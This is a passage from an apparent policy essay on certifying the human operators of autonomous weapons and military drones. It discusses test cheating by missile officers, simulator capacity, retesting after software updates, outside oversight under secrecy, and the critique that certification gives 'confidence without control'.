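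**Paper compliance** is the main threat to the fourth premise. In 2014 the US Air Force implicated nearly 100 nuclear missile officers at a base in Montana in cheating on proficiency tests. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders had treated perfect scores as the route to promotion. This is another reason to allow some misses and to keep individual scores out of promotion decisions. Unannounced tests with new scenarios would also be much harder to cheat on than a written exam. These measures won't help if a commander can overrule the examiner in private, so any waiver should record a name, a reason and an expiry date.

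A country fighting for survival may not be able to wait for certificates, although testing is less of a burden than it sounds. Giving the 29-error test to the roughly 1,500 drone specialists the US Army could train each year would take 7,250 simulator hours, or four simulators each running 2,000 hours a year. The 299-error test would need 38 simulators. The harder problem in wartime is that failing someone leaves a position empty. Until they passed the full test, new pilots could hold a provisional certificate that let them attack only clearly military targets, under supervision and in areas without civilians. Deveraux similarly recommends restricting targets, areas and the time a weapon can operate without human contact.

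If software changes every six weeks, a full five-hour retest after every update would take each operator about 42 hours a year, roughly one working week. A Patriot crew can spare that time, but probably not a drone pilot at the front, who may need an update against new jamming the same day. In that case the army could release the update with a short list of known changes and test a sample of pilots within days. The designers are not ready to release an update if nobody can say how it has changed the system's mistakes.

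Secrecy makes outside checks harder but not impossible. Independent boards already examine the crews who run nuclear reactors on American submarines and aircraft carriers. Examiners with security clearance could keep the scenarios secret while publishing how many crews they tested, how many failed and how many received waivers. An enemy would learn little from those totals. Parliament and the public would still have to trust the examiners to make the scenarios hard enough.

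Some critics object that certified people can make an unacceptable weapon look acceptable. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times in March 2026 that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions gives "confidence without control". Dickerson's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It stopped so often for trivial reasons that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. The machine gave six patients overdoses, and three of them died. Certifying those operators would have reassured patients without making the software safe.

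Under Deveraux's proposal, planning by a certified staff would count as the "appropriate" human judgement that American policy requires. But a certificate issued months before an attack cannot show that the staff used good judgement in it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* goes further and calls for "meaningful human certification" of the weapons themselves instead of meaningful human control over them. Certification would then replace some of the human control that critics want to keep.

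Certification can answer part of the objection if examiners can fail the system as well as the crew. If rested, well-trained crews repeatedly miss the planted errors, more training is unlikely to help, and the examiner should refuse to approve the system for that use. Certification does not answer governments that think it wrong to let a machine choose human targets, because their objection does not depend on how well the crew performs.
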